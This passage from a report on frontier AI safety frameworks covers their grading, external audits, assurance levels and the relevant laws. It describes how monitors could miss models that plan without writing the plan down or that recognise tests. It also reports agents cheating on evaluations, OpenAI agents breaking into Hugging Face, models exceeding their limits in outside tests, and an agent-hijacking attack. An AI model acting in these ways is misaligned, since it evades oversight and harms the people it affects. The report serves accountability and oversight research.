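METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the same twelve companies but gives no grades. It quotes their policies side by side and counts how many contain each of nine elements. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often to test, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to bringing out a model's full abilities in tests.

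Counting how many companies address a topic avoids arguments about weights but shows little about how strong their commitments are. METR includes OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the companies that address the timing of evaluations, and a commitment to test before release is enough to be included. SaferAI gave all three zero on evaluation frequency because its criterion requires repeated tests at set intervals of time and computing power.

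The quotations can show differences that a count or a score would not. In the biology excerpts that METR reproduces, OpenAI compares what a novice could do with its model to what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Amazon, as quoted earlier, compares its model with whatever is publicly available. If a competitor released a dangerous model, only Amazon's baseline would change, and Amazon could then release an equally dangerous model without crossing its own threshold.

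An assessor can first use the count to find missing elements, then read the excerpts to see what the remaining elements mean, and score only the criteria that matter for the decision. A regulator could start with the EU's Code, which requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

### Objections to grading

A company with a good framework may not follow it. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report. A company can also be careful in private but write little down. SaferAI replies that it chose practices that companies ought to commit to in public, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair reply if the framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account, but somebody has to audit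 the company to find out what it actually does.

Scoring also depends on judgement. At SaferAI, one researcher initially scored three dimensions and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This catches mistakes, but reviewers who can see the first score may be drawn towards it. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions so that others could check its work.

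Small differences in score mean little. The criterion on covering known risks carries 5 percent of the total, so raising a company's grade on it by one step, from 50 to 75 percent, adds 1.25 points to its overall score. That is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, or between Meta and Google DeepMind. The ranking also depends on the weights. If governance were left out, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33 percent to 29, and Meta and Google DeepMind would tie. The finding that all the companies scored low is more dependable, since none reached 50 percent in any dimension.

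SaferAI disclosed that it also helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI's staff had developed the standard too, so G42 had help from people who knew what the graders would look for. The conflict has little effect on the main results. Without G42, the median is still 18 percent and the peer ceiling falls only from 54 to about 52 percent. G42's own rank deserves more caution, and an unconnected grader should have scored that framework.

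The hardest objection is that companies need flexibility because they are still learning which tests and safeguards work, and a firm promise made too early could commit them to a useless test. A demanding checklist may also be excessive for a company like Cohere, which isn't among the leaders in capability. Cohere left out autonomous models, saying that research on their dangers was immature, and SaferAI gave that justification a score of 10 percent.

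SaferAI acknowledges that its standard is an aspiration drawn from industries with decades of experience, and that vague or postponed commitments may suit a framework meant for internal learning. But California and the EU now use frameworks to hold companies to account, and vague wording is a defect for that purpose. On some criteria, a company can also earn credit by letting outsiders verify its practice instead of making a firm public promise. A company that needs discretion could specify when that discretion applies, who may use it, and how soon they must publish their reasons. The company would still have room to learn, and outsiders could see when it had departed from its plan.

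### When a revision is a retreat

A framework written in 2023 ought to change, so revising it isn't evidence of bad faith. An assessor can compare the old and new texts and list what the company no longer has to do, then check whether the company replaced each lost requirement with an equally strong one, whether it gave its reasons, and whether the old rule was about to put the company at a disadvantage.

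Assessors can learn from when a company changes its framework. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published a month after the model, no longer had those thresholds. They may have been badly chosen, but SaferAI found no clear justification for the changes. Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards a week before it released Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard. SB 53 now requires companies to justify material changes, so assessors at least have a stated reason to examine.

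Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy is a harder case. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new version, released on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. Anthropic (2026) said the revision would keep what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

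Anthropic handled the change well in some respects. It published its reasoning at length, which SaferAI contrasts with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. It also took on new duties, including regular public risk reports and outside reviews of them. The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded, since the previous version already said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor developed equally dangerous models without similar protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

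The public can learn from a risk report that a model is dangerous, but the old pledge would have required Anthropic to pause. The company may be right that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. An assessor should record this reason for changing the commitment, and also that the new commitment is weaker.

A conditional pledge can still have value if outsiders can tell when its conditions are met. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of pausing frontier development if other leading companies in several countries stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. A grader could reasonably give such a pledge 10 or 25 percent. It would deserve a higher score if it named the companies that must take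 part, the evidence that would show they had stopped, and a body outside those companies to judge that evidence.

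## Having the assessment checked by outsiders

A safety framework shows what a company has promised, and a system card shows the results it chose to publish. Readers can't confirm from these documents that staff followed the procedure, that customers received the model that was tested, or that a safeguard works as described. An outsider with enough access can check all of this.

Anthropic publishes how many actions its internal monitor blocks, but not how many harmful actions it misses. According to METR (2026), a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in March 2026 and reported several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found weaknesses.

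### Four kinds of check

- A pre-release test examines a model. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in this way and published a summary in September 2026.
- An audit of the organisation examines how a company makes decisions, protects its computers and uses its own models, and whether it does what it says. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of one part of this, an assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
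- A government evaluation can cover the same ground, but a public body carries it out. That body may know about threats that are secret and, where the law allows, can demand access.
- A safety case review examines the company's argument that a risk is acceptable, and the evidence behind it.

A test can be right about one model and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe several ways it happens. An evaluator may approve the public chatbot while staff use a riskier model that nobody outside has seen. The company may loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when an agent splits the work into small steps. The public service may be secure while the model's weights are stored on poorly protected servers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess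 the company as a whole.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a risk is acceptable under stated conditions. Its main claim rests on several narrower claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is checking four such claims at OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The four can be arranged as a short safety case whose main claim would be that models used inside the company are very unlikely to work against it unnoticed.

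| Supporting claim | Evidence to examine | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records of changes made during training | Tasks on which models scored better by hiding what they did |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Results of evaluations and red teaming | Signs that the models recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted it during internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour | Missing records, or models that could delete them |
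| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | Trials with planted examples | Models that can plan without writing the plan down |

A reviewer has to check how the claims depend on each other as well as the evidence for each one. Suppose models attempted subversion five times during internal use. If the monitors catch half of such attempts, the chance that they would miss all five is only 3 percent. If they catch a tenth, the chance is 59 percent. A clean record of internal use is therefore good evidence against such attempts with the better monitors, but almost worthless with the weaker ones.

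METR has reviewed several arguments of this kind. According to METR (2025), the evidence for one of Anthropic's 2025 risk reports included capability tests, the behaviour of models already in use, and their similarity to earlier generations. As mentioned earlier, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, found the company's February argument about automated research inadequately supported. That criticism doesn't establish that the risk was high, but it did have an effect. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published an updated version of the review as well as the original.

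### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they "found no serious problems" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reader can rely on such a statement. The costs they give are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access and evidence | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
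|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
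| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some access to models' internal workings; samples of training logs; computing and incident records; staff interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or several parties working together |
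| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues think all frontier AI should get at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They think AAL-4 may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

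Cost is a minor obstacle to audits at the recommended levels. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the American state laws, would spend 0.2 percent of that revenue on a $1 million audit.

Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would carry out these audits, and the paper lists a METR review among the first AAL-1 audits. These contributors have an interest in more auditing, but the levels are useful even to a sceptic because they require an auditor to state what the evidence can't rule out. The public often believes a clean financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, which is more than auditors promise.

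Anthropic has given outside evaluators the most access so far. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, because customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits.

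### What is law and what is voluntary

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but needn't use any |
| EU AI Act | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it |
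| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories have outside evaluators test their models, with exceptions |
| Agreements with American and British government institutes | Voluntary | Early access to some models and products |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Six companies promise to use an external auditor or evaluator |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | Access on terms that each company negotiates |
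| SAFE AI Act | Proposed, as a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

No American law yet in effect requires a frontier developer to have its risk assessment checked by outsiders. Under the EU's Code, a signatory can skip the external test if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

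President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. It creates no legal duties. It also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can decide what counts as an independent check.

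Government testing has already found flaws that a company missed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and kept attacking it after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

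The draft SAFE AI Act would make such access compulsory, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would rather have private auditors do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and that no single institution should hold all the power of oversight. But private auditors have only the access that companies grant them. The law could fix this by giving accredited auditors a right of access and having a public body check their work, so civil servants would not have to be in charge of every test.

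### What gets in the way

#### Time and access

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate on its premises. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, although OpenAI's own report also covered earlier and later events. The investigation was meant to last two days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that it took six days over three visits, and that the investigators received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. Under the original plan, they would have drawn their conclusions from incomplete records.

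In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November is narrower. Its four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

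The programme still gives assessors access to much that the public never sees, including unreleased models and training data. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

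#### Control over what gets published

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

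Ten days later Anthropic announced terms under which it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, has less access and needs the company's approval to publish. A favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than one from METR, whatever the quality of the work, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

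#### Payment and dependence

Companies usually pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when a few large clients provide most of an auditor's income. Other industries treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged them equal fees would need at least seven clients to keep each under 15 percent, and ten to keep each at 10 percent. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 companies to be subject to the systemic-risk duties, so a specialist auditor would have to win most of the market or find other work.

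Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on outside investigators. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, according to a passage quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators still said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They changed its structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. An auditor with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

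#### Too few auditors

METR's list of its 2026 work includes six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring, and two of OpenAI's. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. If its methods miss a type of danger, that danger could go unnoticed at both companies. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but worsen the shortage of evaluators.

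Outside testing adds some risk. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests at two outside partners, in some cases with lowered safeguards. METR reported two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Auditors who hold a company's secrets need security nearly as strong as the company's.

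### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees speaking freely. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang the previous week. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem wasn't limited to their work with an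 outside group.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. In an open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said they had acted within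 the company's working norms at the time.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the researchers did, METR declined to comment on the firings, and much of the researchers' account concerns private conversations. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful work with an evaluator. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, though Korbak regards the new programme as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise.

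Whichever account is correct, other employees who aren't sure which conversations with an auditor are allowed will probably say less. A company can reduce this by writing down what staff may share, naming a person who can answer questions quickly, and letting auditors interview employees in private. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter from evaluators that asks for protection from retaliation, along with broad access and independent control of findings.

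### A checklist for judging a risk assessment

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds information without a good reason. Readers of a published risk assessment can do the same when it leaves one of these questions unanswered.

1. Does it cover risks that are hard to measure? OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 and brought manipulation back only after new laws called for it.
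2. How much risk will the company accept? None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI graded stated a tolerance as a probability and a severity.
3. Does the assessment cover training and internal use? The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.
4. How hard did the testers try? In the study of open-ended AI research, agents left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.
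5. Did the company say beforehand which result would cross its threshold? Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for not doing so when it judged the biological abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2.
6. Did anyone check for cheating? METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating.
7. Does the evidence on safeguards show what they miss? Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than its predecessor, which could mean a more accurate filter or a weaker one.
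8. What would make the company assess the model again? California lets developers choose their own triggers, including ones they will rarely meet.
9. Has the company weakened any of its rules, and did it explain why? xAI removed its specific thresholds for hacking after Grok 4 had exceeded them.
10. Who checked the work, what could they see, and who controlled what they published? At OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigators had to point out gaps in the records before they got a fuller set.
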